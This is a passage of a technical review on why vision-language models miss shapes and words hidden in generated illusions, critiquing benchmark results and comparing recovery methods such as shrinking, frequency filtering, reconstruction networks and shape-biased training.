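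The paper also states that people score above 95% in all conditions, but its table has six human scores below that. Five are for illusions and range from 79.98% to 89.11%. The sixth, for locating features on augmented faces, is 93.22%. A later passage describes the decline more accurately, though it calls a loss of up to 20 points mild.

Two annotators produced these figures from 100 samples of each set, and their answers agreed 94.5% of the time. Two people are too few to show how much viewers differ. Their errors suggest that the target was hard to find in perhaps one illusion in six, so a model shouldn't be expected to reach 100%. But this explains only a small part of the gap, since Gemma-3-27B beat chance on hidden faces by 18 points, compared with 64 for the annotators.

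### Guided localisation may not require looking

The scores for guided localisation look very different. The table gives average IoU in percent, again for original / augmented / illusion.

| | Faces | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 90.57 / 90.23 / 85.33 | 97.54 / 97.48 / 95.35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.65 / 99.17 / 16.52 | 99.99 / 99.95 / 54.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 99.99 / 99.93 / 39.65 | 98.64 / 97.97 / 50.55 |
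| Gemma-3-4B | 99.83 / 99.72 / 61.92 | 99.99 / 99.99 / 99.69 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.54 / 98.47 / 51.86 | 99.99 / 99.99 / 99.28 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.58 / 97.38 / 25.86 | 99.99 / 99.99 / 80.27 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 99.99 / 99.99 / 66.84 | 99.99 / 99.99 / 99.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning | 96.99 / 95.50 / 17.79 | 72.99 / 66.76 / 47.82 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 49.41 / 53.39 / 52.34 | 98.61 / 98.12 / 95.42 |
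| InternVL3.5-14B, reasoning | 85.04 / 81.49 / 11.17 | 99.22 / 97.30 / 92.89 |
| People | 95.66 / 93.22 / 81.88 | 99.99 / 99.99 / 99.99 |

Both kinds of alteration keep the layout, so the prompt already contains the correct boxes for the altered picture. A model could copy them and get full marks without looking at either picture. The paper doesn't test for this, so what follows is an inference from the scores.

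An average IoU of 99.99% is too precise for a model that works by sight. Shifting a 100 × 100 pixel box sideways by one pixel lowers its IoU to 98%, which is also how closely the researchers' own boxes agreed with MediaPipe's. Qwen2.5-VL-3B shows the clearest sign of copying. It performed at chance in the grid even when it had to find an identical face, yet it "located" the features of hidden faces with an IoU of 85.33%, better than people did.

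The human scores for words have the same problem. The annotators failed to match 16% of the hidden words but boxed them with an IoU of 99.99%, which suggests that they used the supplied box too.

Even if copying always works, a model could score low on illusions by returning empty lists. The prompt says that a face or word is present but also tells the model to return an empty list if it can't confidently locate anything. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B copied the boxes for one hidden face in six and returned an empty list for the rest, it would score about 17%, close to its actual 16.52%. A model that tried to find the features but put the boxes in the wrong place could get the same score.

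Anvekar and colleagues define transfer retention as the IoU on altered pictures divided by the IoU on originals. On illusions of faces, it is 94% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 17% for the 7B model. They treat such results as a failure of larger models at a simple task, but the results could equally mean that the larger model reported no face while the smaller one copied the boxes regardless. InternVL3.5-14B has a retention of 106% because its IoU on the originals was unusually low.

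The semi-guided task is harder to solve by copying, and all the models did much worse on it. Given the box around the nose, they struggled to place the nearby eyes and mouth. Lack of practice with coordinates can't be the whole reason, because the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen Team describes training that family on boxes and points for objects in over 10,000 categories. Moving the face to another part of the altered picture would make the supplied boxes wrong, which would show whether the models copy them in the guided task.

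### Model size

Larger models usually did better on original pictures. But from the 7B to the 72B version of Qwen2.5-VL, the face matching score fell from 78.21% to 51.48%, while the face grid score rose from 64.75% to 98.25%. The larger model can evidently compare faces, so its poor matching is more likely a problem with the format. Anvekar and colleagues also define an average gain per doubling of model size. This average would hide the drop, because face matching still gains about 4 points per doubling from 3B to 72B.

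They conclude that illusions hurt mid-sized models most and that Gemma-3-12B is more brittle than Gemma-3-4B. In matching, however, Gemma-3-4B was already at chance on original faces, so it had no margin above chance to lose. In the face grid, where both models started above chance, the 12B model kept 25% of that margin and the 4B model kept 19%. Gemma-3-27B kept only 14% in the same task, so robustness doesn't reliably increase or decrease with model size.

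### Reasoning mode

The two InternVL3.5 models mostly scored lower with written reasoning on original and augmented pictures, despite the claim in the paper's summary that reasoning improves results on both. Across the six combinations of task and set, the reasoning versions did better in two of twelve comparisons on original pictures and one of twelve on augmented ones, all in guided localisation. On illusions, reasoning raised the 14B model's scores in matching and in the grid by 0.5 to 5.9 points.

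The 8B model's losses are so large that answer format is again a likely cause. Its accuracy in the word grid fell from 47.00% to 6.25%, far below chance. Its IoU on original words fell from 99.99% to 72.99%, even though the prompt contained the right answer.

The comparison also doesn't isolate reasoning. The JSON format puts an explanation before the final answer for every model, so the ordinary versions reasoned in writing too, only more briefly. The longer reasoning wasn't designed for this kind of task either. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes examples of detailed reasoning written by a large reasoning model, on subjects such as mathematics and science.

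Anvekar and colleagues also compared the length of the reasoning with its outcome. On original faces, the reasoning that corrected errors was mostly short, while some failures ran to about 2,000 tokens. On illusions, the model usually stopped reasoning early, and the rare corrections came from longer reasoning. In their talk, they recommend longer reasoning for difficult pictures. But difficult pictures may simply produce longer reasoning, so a proper test would fix the length in advance.

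### Position and gender gaps

Because each original appears in all four cells of the grid, the team could measure how much accuracy depends on position:

position gap = accuracy in the best cell − accuracy in the worst cell

Several models had gaps of more than 50 points, and some were close to 90. A model that always picks the same cell would have a gap of 100 points and an accuracy of exactly 25%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B probably nearly did this, since its three scores on faces were closer to 25% than random guesses would usually be. A small gap isn't necessarily good. The reasoning version of InternVL3.5-8B had the smallest gap on words because it was wrong almost everywhere.

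The answer codes could add to the gap. The prompt defines [0,1] as the top right cell and [1,0] as the bottom left, so the vertical position comes first. A model that saw every image correctly but put the horizontal position first would swap these two cells, score 50% and have a gap of 100 points. The prompt does explain the codes, but the paper doesn't report how often models mixed them up.

The gender gap is the score on male faces minus the score on female faces. The paper reports gender gaps for the InternVL and Gemma models, especially Gemma-3-12B, whose position gap was small for men and among the worst for women. The gender gap was also clear for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 72B when they had to locate the mouth in the semi-guided task.

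These findings are tentative because of the sample size. If about 50 of the tested faces were men and 50 women, the difference between two accuracies near 80% would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. The 15 altered versions of each face do little to reduce that error because they all show the same person. The distractors could also make one group's questions harder, if CLIP finds closer lookalikes for women in this collection than for men, or the reverse. The study didn't examine skin tone, as Anvekar and colleagues acknowledge.

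### Mild augmentations against strong illusions

The study mainly compares 15 mild operations with one strong one. An 11-pixel blur covers about 1% of the picture's width, and people matched every augmented face and word. The study leaves out upsampling and elastic distortion, which did the most damage in tests by Saxena and colleagues. Some of the augmentations are also used in training. Wang and colleagues randomly applied JPEG compression, one of the 15 operations, to InternVL3.5's training images.

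So the results don't show that current models resist pixel-level changes in general, or that illusions are harder for them than augmentations when both are equally hard for people. For a fairer comparison, the team could have increased the blur on faces until people scored about 89%, as they did on the illusions, and then tested the models on those images. Testing several conditioning strengths, rather than one for faces and another for words, would also have helped show whether a model fails on all hidden faces or only on faint ones.

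### Encoder or language model

Anvekar and colleagues argue that the models fail on illusions because developers have enlarged the language model while holding the vision encoder fixed. This is literally how developers built only one of the families, Gemma 3. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a single encoder with 400 million parameters that the 4B, 12B and 27B models share and that stays frozen during training. The three Qwen2.5-VL models have encoders of the same design, but the last stage of training adjusts the encoder and the language model together. Wang and colleagues started the 8B and 14B InternVL3.5 models from the same encoder, then updated all parameters jointly. Anvekar and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the encoder "was never aligned jointly" in the two models they are discussing, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3.5-14B.

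Gemma allows a cleaner comparison because all three sizes receive the same visual features, so differences between them must come from the rest of the model. On original words, matching accuracy rose with model size from 23.00% to 66.00% and then 96.00%, so the encoder had preserved the necessary information and the smaller models failed to use it. In the face grid, the 27B model did worse than the 12B model, and the encoder can't be the cause of that difference either.

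On hidden words, all three Gemma models scored between 29% and 32%. The encoder may have lost the letters, or its features may contain them in a form that none of the three language models can use. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A more direct test would compare the encoder's features for the illusion with those for each candidate word and check whether the right word is closest. Another would train a probe on the features.

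Another test would be to use a larger encoder. InternVL3.5's 38B model has an encoder of 5.5 billion parameters, about 18 times the size of the one in the 8B and 14B models. The 30B model keeps the small encoder, and its language model is roughly the same total size as the 38B model's, although it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. If the 38B model did much better on illusions than the 30B model, that would be some evidence for the paper's explanation, but the study tested neither model.

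## Recovering hidden shapes by shrinking, filtering or reconstruction

Changing a picture before a model receives it takes much less work than replacing the model's encoder. A program can imitate squinting or stepping back by blurring or shrinking the picture, as the filter in *Illusory VQA* did. Later studies tried to explain why such changes work, and one replaced the blurring and shrinking with a network that redraws the hidden shape.

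### Why shrinking can help

Suppose a program reduces the 512-pixel village with the hidden E to 40 pixels. A pattern of alternating light and dark needs at least two pixels per cycle, so the small picture can't hold any pattern whose period in the original was shorter than

2 × 512 / 40 = 25.6 pixels

If the program averages neighbouring pixels as it shrinks the picture, window frames and roof tiles blend into an even tone. The E stays visible because its main structure repeats about every 100 pixels. A stroke that was 60 pixels wide is still almost 5 pixels wide after shrinking.

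Shrinking also brings the parts of the letter closer together. With patches of 14 × 14 pixels, a 400-pixel-high E spans about 29 rows of patches in the original but only two or three in the small picture, so the encoder no longer has to combine faint differences across hundreds of patches. If a model can read the small picture, the loss of detail, the smaller letter, or both could be the reason.

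### SemVink and HC-Bench

Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, tested shrinking on HC-Bench, a set of 112 generated pictures. Half of them hide a word, in Latin or another script (mostly Chinese), and half hide an object such as a face, an animal or a vehicle. They set the conditioning strength between 1.2 and 1.4 because they found that people couldn't see the hidden content below that range and that the pictures looked unnatural above it. The public release, which JohnnyZeppelin describes in *HC-Bench*, is larger, with 112 text items, 56 hidden objects, 56 plain object pictures and 53 pictures collected elsewhere.

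The 11 tested VLMs included o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When asked directly, they found 0% to 5.36% of the hidden words or objects. Telling them to zoom or adjust the contrast hardly helped, nor did giving them worked examples. After a program shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, accuracy rose to between 91% and 100%. The paper's summary gives the accuracy as over 99%, but only five of the 11 models reached that level on words and objects combined, and the average is about 98%.

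Some of this gain may come from the procedure. Li and colleagues chose the range of sizes by testing five models on a single picture, and they don't give one fixed size for the main experiment. If they tried several sizes per picture and counted a success at any of them, each model had several chances. When a model failed the direct question, the protocol also allowed a follow-up that contained the answer, such as whether there was a cat silhouette, so a model that tends to agree would pass. The models rarely agreed when shown the full-size pictures, so shrinking clearly changed something, but only follow-ups with a wrong answer could show whether they saw the shape.

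The team attributes the failure to redundancy in the encoder's output. It counted about 1,000 nearly identical image tokens for large pictures and about 10 for small ones. But these counts may reflect only the size of the picture, since large pictures produce more tokens of every kind. In the paper's illustration, the model fails with 666 consecutive image tokens and succeeds with 10. At 28 × 28 pixels per token, those are the total token counts for pictures of 1,024 × 512 pixels (37 × 18 tokens) and 128 × 64 pixels (5 × 2 tokens).

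### SMSP and IlluChar

In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (March 2026) argue more specifically that fine background detail draws a model's attention away from the coarser hidden pattern. They built IlluChar, a dataset of about 3,600 pictures that hide digits, letters or Chinese characters. About 1,050 are scenes made with Stable Diffusion and ControlNet. The rest use artificial textures, such as stripes or dots, that differ slightly inside the character. The team removed pictures in which the generator had destroyed the character. Ten people with unlimited time then recognised at least 99% of the characters on both kinds of background.

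Two measurements support the explanation. First, the hidden-character pictures have much more energy at middle and high spatial frequencies than the same characters in black on white. This is true of almost any detailed picture, so it shows only that the background contains fine detail. Second, Tu and colleagues checked how many of the regions with the top 20% of attention scores in a CLIP encoder lay on the characters. Nearly all did in the black-on-white pictures, compared with 59.6% in the hidden-character ones. Progressively removing high frequencies raised this share to 73.7%.

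Filtering therefore moves attention towards the character, but this doesn't show that misplaced attention caused the failure. Removing detail also makes the character clearer, so the encoder may attend to it more because it can now detect it.

The SMSP method gives the model the original picture and three processed versions at once. To make each version, the program filters out all spatial frequencies above a cut-off, shrinks the result and pastes it onto a white canvas of the original size. For IlluChar's 1,000-pixel pictures, the three versions keep patterns of up to about 6, 12 and 25 cycles across the image and are shrunk to 100, 200 and 400 pixels, respectively. The strongest processing suits large characters, and the mildest suits small ones.

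The table shows percentage accuracy on the generated scenes. The "squinting prompt" instructs the model to imagine squinting and looking from far away.

| Model | Original picture | Squinting prompt | *Illusory VQA* filter | SMSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 44.8 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 4.4 | 4.4 | 52.7 | 82.4 |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.9 | 4.7 | 50.5 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2 | 6.1 | 49.8 | 56.6 |
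| GPT-5.2 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 33.0 | 50.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 22.0 | 41.9 |

Several of these models are newer than those in the 2024 hidden-shape tests, but without processing they still missed about 95% of the characters. Model size made little difference, as the two Qwen models differ by less than a point. Describing the right operation in words barely helped, but applying it to the pixels raised accuracy by 38 to 78 points.

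Including the original picture protects the model's ordinary abilities. With SMSP, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on three standard question-answering tests changed by between −3 and +1 points. Without the original, accuracy on one of them fell from 71.0% to 25.5%. SMSP uses nearly three times as many input tokens and takes about a third more time.

### Detail or size

Comparing SMSP's two steps can separate the effect of removing detail from that of making the shape smaller. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 31.8% of large characters when the program only shrank the pictures, 42.8% when it only filtered them, and 77.2% when it did both. The strongest filter removes all detail finer than 6 cycles per image. A picture 100 pixels wide can hold 50 cycles, so shrinking the filtered picture to that width removes no further detail. The rise from 42.8% to 77.2% must therefore come from the character being smaller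 or from the white border around it.

The models therefore seem to have trouble with shapes that spread over too many patches, as well as with fine detail. Results by character size also suggest this. Without any processing, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 0.6% of the large characters on the artificial textures, 11.4% of the medium ones and 48.7% of the small ones. This comparison is less controlled, because most of the large characters are single Chinese characters while the small ones appear in longer strings. But the model read 87.1% of the large characters when they were plain black on white, so their complexity can't explain most of the gap.

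### Adaptive View Retrieval

Moderation systems that judge only the original picture can miss hidden content that people are able to read. Chen and Soydaner proposed a detection method for this problem in July 2026, which they call Adaptive View Retrieval. It makes seven versions of each picture: the original, one with more contrast, one that shows edges, three that separate foreground from background, and one with heavy blur. It does the same to a library of templates, which are plain pictures of known messages. A CLIP encoder turns every version into features, and the program scores each template j by

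S_j = τ Σ α_k · cos(z_k, z_jk), summed over the seven versions k

Here z_k and z_jk are the features of version k of the picture and of the template, and τ is a scaling factor. A small network sets the weights α_k for each picture, so blur can get more weight in one and the foreground mask in another. A second small network classifies whether the combined features indicate harmful content.

On illusions with either harmful messages or harmless digits, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2%, the average of the share of harmful pictures it caught (95.9%) and the share of harmless ones it passed (90.6%). Using only the original version gave 79.5%, and weighting all seven versions equally gave 89.1%. The full method's results varied by about 3 points between training runs, so the advantage of adjustable weights is less certain than that of using several versions.

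The test had 1,170 pictures and, judging by the error counts, only about 180 of them were harmless. Those harmless pictures all contained hidden digits, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs, which make up most of what a platform has to check, is unknown. The method works by matching known messages, and Chen and Soydaner report that it does worse on unfamiliar families of symbols.

### How ControlTrace reconstructs the control image

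Any filter that keeps the hidden shape also keeps the village's own large dark areas, such as a hillside in shadow, because they have the same spatial frequencies. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with ControlTrace, a small network that learns to redraw the control image from the finished picture.

To train the network, the team generated 12,000 scenes from 2,000 simple control images and 750 scene descriptions, at a conditioning strength of 1.0, and paired each scene with its control image. They used most of the pairs for training and the rest for validation and internal tests. The network is a U-Net with the same kind of encoder, decoder and skip connections as Stable Diffusion's denoising network. It has 8.4 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the VLM that reads its output.

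With c for the true control image and ĝ for the network's version, the main part of the training loss is

L_rec = average of |ĝ − c| + 1 − cos(ĝ, c)

The first term penalises wrong brightness at each pixel, and the cosine term compares the two images as a whole. Two other terms, weighted 0.25 and 0.5, reward correctly placed edges. Because the same control image appears in several scenes, the network has to learn to ignore the scenery. After training, the network needs only the finished picture as input, and a VLM then names what the reconstruction shows.

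The test set, FreqBlind, has 50 outlines of animals and objects and 50 four-letter strings, half of them real words and half pronounceable non-words. Each target appears in 20 scenes at three strengths, for a total of 6,000 pictures. None of the control images or scene descriptions appeared in training. The model has to name the shape without a list of options.

### Results by strength

The table shows accuracy in percent with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the VLM. For Adaptive View Retrieval, Liu and colleagues used only the seven versions, without the template library. They had the VLM answer once for each version and scored its most frequent answer.

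| | Outlines: 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | All | Words: 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read directly | 1.1 | 5.5 | 12.3 | 6.30 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 2.57 |
| SemVink, 40 pixels | 2.8 | 18.1 | 37.4 | 19.43 | 9.1 | 68.8 | 82.9 | 53.60 |
| SMSP | 12.7 | 40.1 | 47.2 | 33.33 | 17.6 | 80.2 | 92.3 | 63.37 |
| Seven versions, vote | 2.9 | 18.5 | 36.7 | 19.37 | 0.6 | 17.1 | 51.4 | 23.03 |
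| ControlTrace | 45.4 | 65.6 | 69.6 | 60.21 | 28.3 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 61.62 |

ControlTrace did best on outlines at every strength, and its lead was largest where the shape was faintest. The highest possible score is below 100%, because the VLM named only 78% of the outlines when given the plain control images. At a strength of 2.0, the reconstructions were therefore almost as readable as the control images.

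The comparison with SMSP may be somewhat unfair. The published formula shrinks a 512-pixel picture to about 51, 102 and 205 pixels. Liu and colleagues used 100, 200 and 400 pixels, so the hidden shapes were about twice as large relative to the canvas as they should have been. SMSP helps with large shapes partly by making them small, so the original settings might have scored higher. But simple filters also did poorly on the faintest outlines. The best of 27 single operations, a strong blur, scored 15.0%.

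The advantage over SMSP on faint outlines also held with three other VLMs as readers, and it ranged from 15 to 39 points across all four. Reconstruction added little time, 7.4 milliseconds on top of the 138.6 that a direct answer took.

In another control experiment, the team trained the same network to produce a greyscale version of the scene at strength 2.0 instead of the control image. Accuracy on faint outlines was only 13.27%. The VLM reads only 12.3% of real scenes at that strength, so even a perfect reconstruction would have scored about as low, and the result doesn't show that the network failed at its task. The VLM benefited from the removal of the scenery, not just from a stronger shape.

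### Words and anagrams

On words, SMSP did as well as ControlTrace overall and better at the two higher strengths. At strength 2.0, it also beat the VLM's 80% score on plain control images of words. ControlTrace's cleaner pictures didn't produce a better score, perhaps because a reconstruction can hardly be easier to read than the control image it imitates, whereas SMSP gives the model four views, including the original scene.

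Part of the success with words comes from knowledge of language. The team replaced 25 real words with anagrams in the same font, and accuracy fell by 34.8 points for SemVink, 23.2 for SMSP, 24.3 for the vote over seven versions and 31.8 for ControlTrace. A model that makes out three letters of a familiar word can guess the fourth, which it can't do with an anagram. Rearranging the letters also changes the overall shape, as Liu and colleagues point out, and a model may misspell an unfamiliar string even when it sees every letter. The drop still shows that naming a word correctly is weaker evidence of vision than naming an outline correctly.

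### Other generators, compression and noise

ControlTrace was trained on pictures made with one control network, QR Code Monster, and it often does badly on pictures made with others. The table gives percent accuracy on outlines across all three strengths. SD is Stable Diffusion, and SDXL is a larger version.

| Generator and control network | Read directly | SMSP | ControlTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
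| SD 1.5, QR Code Monster | 10.22 | 37.56 | 63.78 |
| SDXL, QR Code Monster | 13.78 | 38.11 | 43.33 |
| SD 1.5, QR Pattern | 13.78 | 25.89 | 38.44 |
| SD 1.5, QR Code | 5.22 | 22.56 | 4.78 |
| SD 2.1, QR Code | 10.22 | 30.11 | 27.56 |
| SD 1.5, edge drawings | 34.33 | 38.89 | 16.00 |

In the fourth row, reconstruction was no better than reading the picture directly. Many of the pictures must still have contained the shapes, because SMSP recovered more than a fifth of the shapes. In the last row, reconstruction removed information that the VLM could otherwise have used. The network has evidently learned how particular control networks arrange light and dark rather than a general way of finding shapes. Training on pictures from several generators might help, but the team hasn't tested this.

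JPEG compression at quality 75 or 50, moderate Gaussian noise, and shrinking the image to a quarter of its size and enlarging it again changed accuracy on faint outlines by at most 2 points. The hidden shape is coarse, and these operations mainly affect fine detail. But small changes computed to mislead the reconstruction network lowered accuracy on faint outlines from 43.33% to 9.00%.

The team also checked for false reports, using a prompt that allowed the answer "none". At strength 1.0, ControlTrace led the VLM to report something in 61.5% of the pictures with a hidden outline and to name it correctly in 36.3%, compared with 3.9% named correctly for SMSP. In pictures without a hidden object, false reports ranged from 2.9% to 5.3%. The rate was lowest in the set generated with meaningless patterns, such as stripes and blobs, as control images, so ControlTrace was not just reacting to unusual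 light and shadow.

A false-report rate of 5% is still too high for automatic moderation. If 100 pictures in a collection of 100,000 contained a hidden object, the system would flag about 62 of them, along with nearly 5,300 harmless pictures, at the rates measured for faint outlines and ordinary photographs.

### Why SemVink's result did not carry over

On FreqBlind, shrinking to 40 pixels recovered only 19.43% of the outlines and 53.60% of the words, far below the 91% to 100% on HC-Bench. Conditioning strength doesn't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues generated another 3,000 outline pictures at the strengths used for HC-Bench, and SemVink scored between 9.4% and 18.2% accuracy on them.

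They then tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HC-Bench itself, using the 56 objects and 28 Latin words. The table gives accuracy in percent with the original study's direct questions.

| Width of the picture | Objects | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Original size | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 32 pixels | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| 40 pixels | 28.6 | 35.7 |
| 64 pixels | 28.6 | 50.0 |
| 85 pixels | 26.8 | 57.1 |
| 128 pixels | 17.9 | 46.4 |

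Shrinking the pictures helped at every size, but far too little to reproduce the published result. The pictures were the same, so they can't explain the gap. The choice of model probably doesn't either, because Li and colleagues report 100% on words for Qwen2-VL-7B, an older model of the same size from the same family.

Scoring probably explains much of the gap on objects. The original study had people judge the answers and accepted a general category, such as "face". The re-test automatically checked for the specific name, and 14 of the 56 objects are named entities, such as a particular cathedral, or have labels that aren't in English. Scoring can't explain the gap on words, because both studies required the exact text. Other possible causes are the re-test's omission of follow-up questions that contained the answer, and the choice of image width. The best width was 85 pixels for words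 and 40 to 64 for objects, so using one width for all pictures lowers accuracy somewhat.

A third result suggests that such scores depend heavily on the protocol. Chen and Soydaner tested Qwen2-VL-2B on all 112 pictures. It recognised 17.0% at the original size, more than any of the 11 mostly larger models in the first study, but only 2.7% when the pictures were shrunk to 64 pixels. They suggest that a small model gets too little information from such a small picture. Accuracy was 98.2% with their seven versions, but a picture counted as correct if any of the seven answers was right, and picking out the right one requires already knowing the answer. On FreqBlind, switching to this scoring raises the seven versions' accuracy on outlines from 19.37% to 45.10%.

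### What recovery shows about the cause of failure

As with the *Illusory VQA* filter, each success with ControlTrace shows that the picture contained the hidden shape and that the VLM could name it. When no method worked on a picture, the image may have been faulty or the VLM may have been unable to name the shape.

Recovering a hidden shape can't show whether the encoder or the language model failed on the original picture, because shrinking, filtering and reconstruction all change the picture before it reaches the encoder. Finding out requires testing the encoder's features for the original picture.

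ControlTrace also provides little evidence for or against the frequency explanation, because a trained network can use any regularity that a generator leaves in its pictures, including the placement of sharp edges, without ignoring fine detail. The supporting evidence comes from the filters, and SMSP's separate steps show that size matters too.

Whether the VLMs perform worse than people depends on the strength. Liu and colleagues compared models only with each other, and work on HC-Bench had found shapes imperceptible below a strength of 1.2. At 1.0, a VLM that describes only a village may detect about as much as a person would, and ControlTrace may be finding shapes that people would miss. Viewing time also affects human accuracy, which fell from about 99% to 60.0% when Tu and colleagues showed the IlluChar pictures to the same ten people for only one second each. They attribute this to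 the lack of time to squint or move back, though a second also leaves little time to search the picture. The near-perfect human scores come from viewers who could look at a picture for as long as they liked and in more than one way, while the VLMs had to answer from a single fixed view.

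## Training models to rely more on shape

Filters and ControlTrace change the image without changing the model. Researchers have also tried changing how models are trained, usually by altering the training images so that texture predicts the label less well. A network that can no longer identify a cat by its fur has to use something else, and researchers hope it will use shape.

### Stylised images and AugMix

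One early method trains a network on stylised pictures, such as those in Stylized-ImageNet, where each photograph has the surface of a random painting. Developers can mix these with ordinary photographs. If x is a photograph with label y, and φ(x, s) is the same photograph in the style of picture s, the network Θ learns to minimise the average of

½ [ loss(Θ(x), y) + loss(Θ(φ(x, s)), y) ]

The photograph and its stylised copy have the same label and equal weight in training, so the network gains little from relying on any texture that differs between them.

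In *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?*, Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues (2020) used this formula to test whether the styles have to come from paintings. They replaced the paintings with other photographs from the same collection, so a photograph of a dog might take on the colours and patterns of a photograph of a house. The networks still became more robust to the ImageNet-C corruptions. On the larger of two collections, with 120,000 images, photographs worked about as well as paintings. The gain usually shrank when the style had to come from a photograph of the same class, which tends to look more like the original. Lin and colleagues conclude that the styles need to be diverse but don't have to be artistic.

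AugMix needs no style network. It applies a random series of simple operations a, such as shifting, posterising and solarising, and blends the result with the original photograph, using a random weight m:

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · a(x)

The blend keeps the object recognisable even if the operations distort it badly.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared both methods in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. Their largest test, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. They also tested their own method, DeepAugment, which passes each photograph through an image-processing network with randomly altered weights and signals. The table gives error rates in percent, all for ResNet-50 except the last row.

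| Training | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | French storefronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 57.4 |
| Stylised images | 8.9 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | – |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | – |
| ResNet-152, standard | 6.8 | 58.7 | – |

Training on stylised images and training with AugMix each cut error on the renditions by about 5 percentage points, as did using a network with three times as many layers and no special training images. The best combination still misclassified more than half of the renditions. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for worst-case pixel changes, narrowed the gap in error between photographs and renditions from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because error rose more on photographs than on renditions.

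The networks were trained on North American storefronts. On the test storefronts, training with stylised images raised the error, while AugMix lowered it by about a point. Another test used photographs of clothing and varied the size of the garment, the viewpoint and how much of the garment was hidden. The augmentations improved accuracy on unusual photographs only about as much as on ordinary ones. Every method that had helped on ImageNet-C, including the augmentations, also helped on 1,000 real blurry photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues found no method that improved robustness in all the tests, and they conclude that "there is more to robustness than texture bias alone".

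### Unusual shapes and poses

Renditions differ from photographs in many ways at once. To separate the factors, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, collected photographs of ten kinds of object in which only one thing is unusual: the object's shape, pose, texture or surroundings, or the weather. They found many of the photographs with odd search terms such as "car" plus "hotdog", then discarded any with more than one unusual factor. They concluded that augmentation helps with unusual texture, surroundings and weather but slightly lowers accuracy on unusual shapes and poses.

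In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated most of the experiments with 7,983 newly collected photographs, up from 2,632, and the results changed. The table shows how many points each method added to or subtracted from the score of a network with standard training. The first four rows are for classification with ResNet-50, and the last is for object detection, in which a model also has to locate the object.

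| | Ordinary | Shape | Pose | Texture | Context | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised images, 2021 | +1.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 | +2.7 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| AugMix, 2021 | +2.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +5.9 | +3.9 | +6.0 |
| Stylised images, 2023 | −2.7 | −3.1 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| AugMix, 2023 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +3.0 |
| Stylised images, detection, 2023 | +1.3 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +3.4 | +4.1 | +5.1 |

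The losses on shape in 2021 were too small to show that either method did harm. ResNet-50's accuracy on unusual shapes had a margin of ±1.9 points, several times the loss from either method. In the larger test, where the margin was ±0.3, AugMix no longer lowered accuracy on shape or pose. Stylised images did, but they lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by almost as much, so the loss wasn't specific to shape. In detection, stylised images helped everywhere. The 2023 paper still repeats the claim that augmentation reduced performance on shape and pose "in all our experiments", which its own results contradict.

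Augmentation generally helped more with changes in weather than with changes in shape or pose, and in most cases it also helped more with texture and context. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because augmentation changes an object's appearance but not its geometry. They also tested NeMo, a network with an explicit three-dimensional model of each object, on estimating the direction an object faces. It scored 8.2 points higher than a standard network on unusual shapes and 11.7 points higher on unusual poses, but only 1.2 points higher on unusual textures. For changes in shape and pose, building geometry into the network seems to work better than changing the appearance of its training images.

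The team cropped each photograph to the box around the object, which removed most of its surroundings. The context results for classification therefore provide little evidence about how much a classifier relies on a full scene.

### Fine-tuning CLIP on hidden shapes

Another approach is to train directly on stylised illusions. Hemmat and colleagues trained a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder on IllusionBench pictures from five scene types (clouds, forest, ocean, origami and sand dunes). They tested it on the other six, which include the medieval village and Times Square. The test pictures also came from different control images, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising particular silhouettes. It chose among only the 16 shape names, so chance accuracy was 6.25%.

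The methods differ in how much of the model they change. Prompt learning, which keeps the image encoder fixed and adjusts the text that goes with each class name, reached an average accuracy of 13.62%. Training only the encoder's last layer, which projects image features into the space CLIP uses for both images and text, reached 22.36% at best. Training the whole image encoder reached 71.79% with Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures, and 73.00% with a variant called RegMixup.

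Hemmat and colleagues infer that the original features capture shape only partially. This kind of layer can only draw flat boundaries between classes, and the ones it learned did not separate hidden cats from hidden dogs well in the new scenes. The score was still more than three times chance, so the features contained some shape information. More may exist in a form that a single layer can't use, or at earlier stages of the encoder. The layer may also have learned patterns that work only in clouds and forests. Testing it on new pictures from the five training scenes would help show whether the features lacked shape information or the layer failed to generalize to other scenes.

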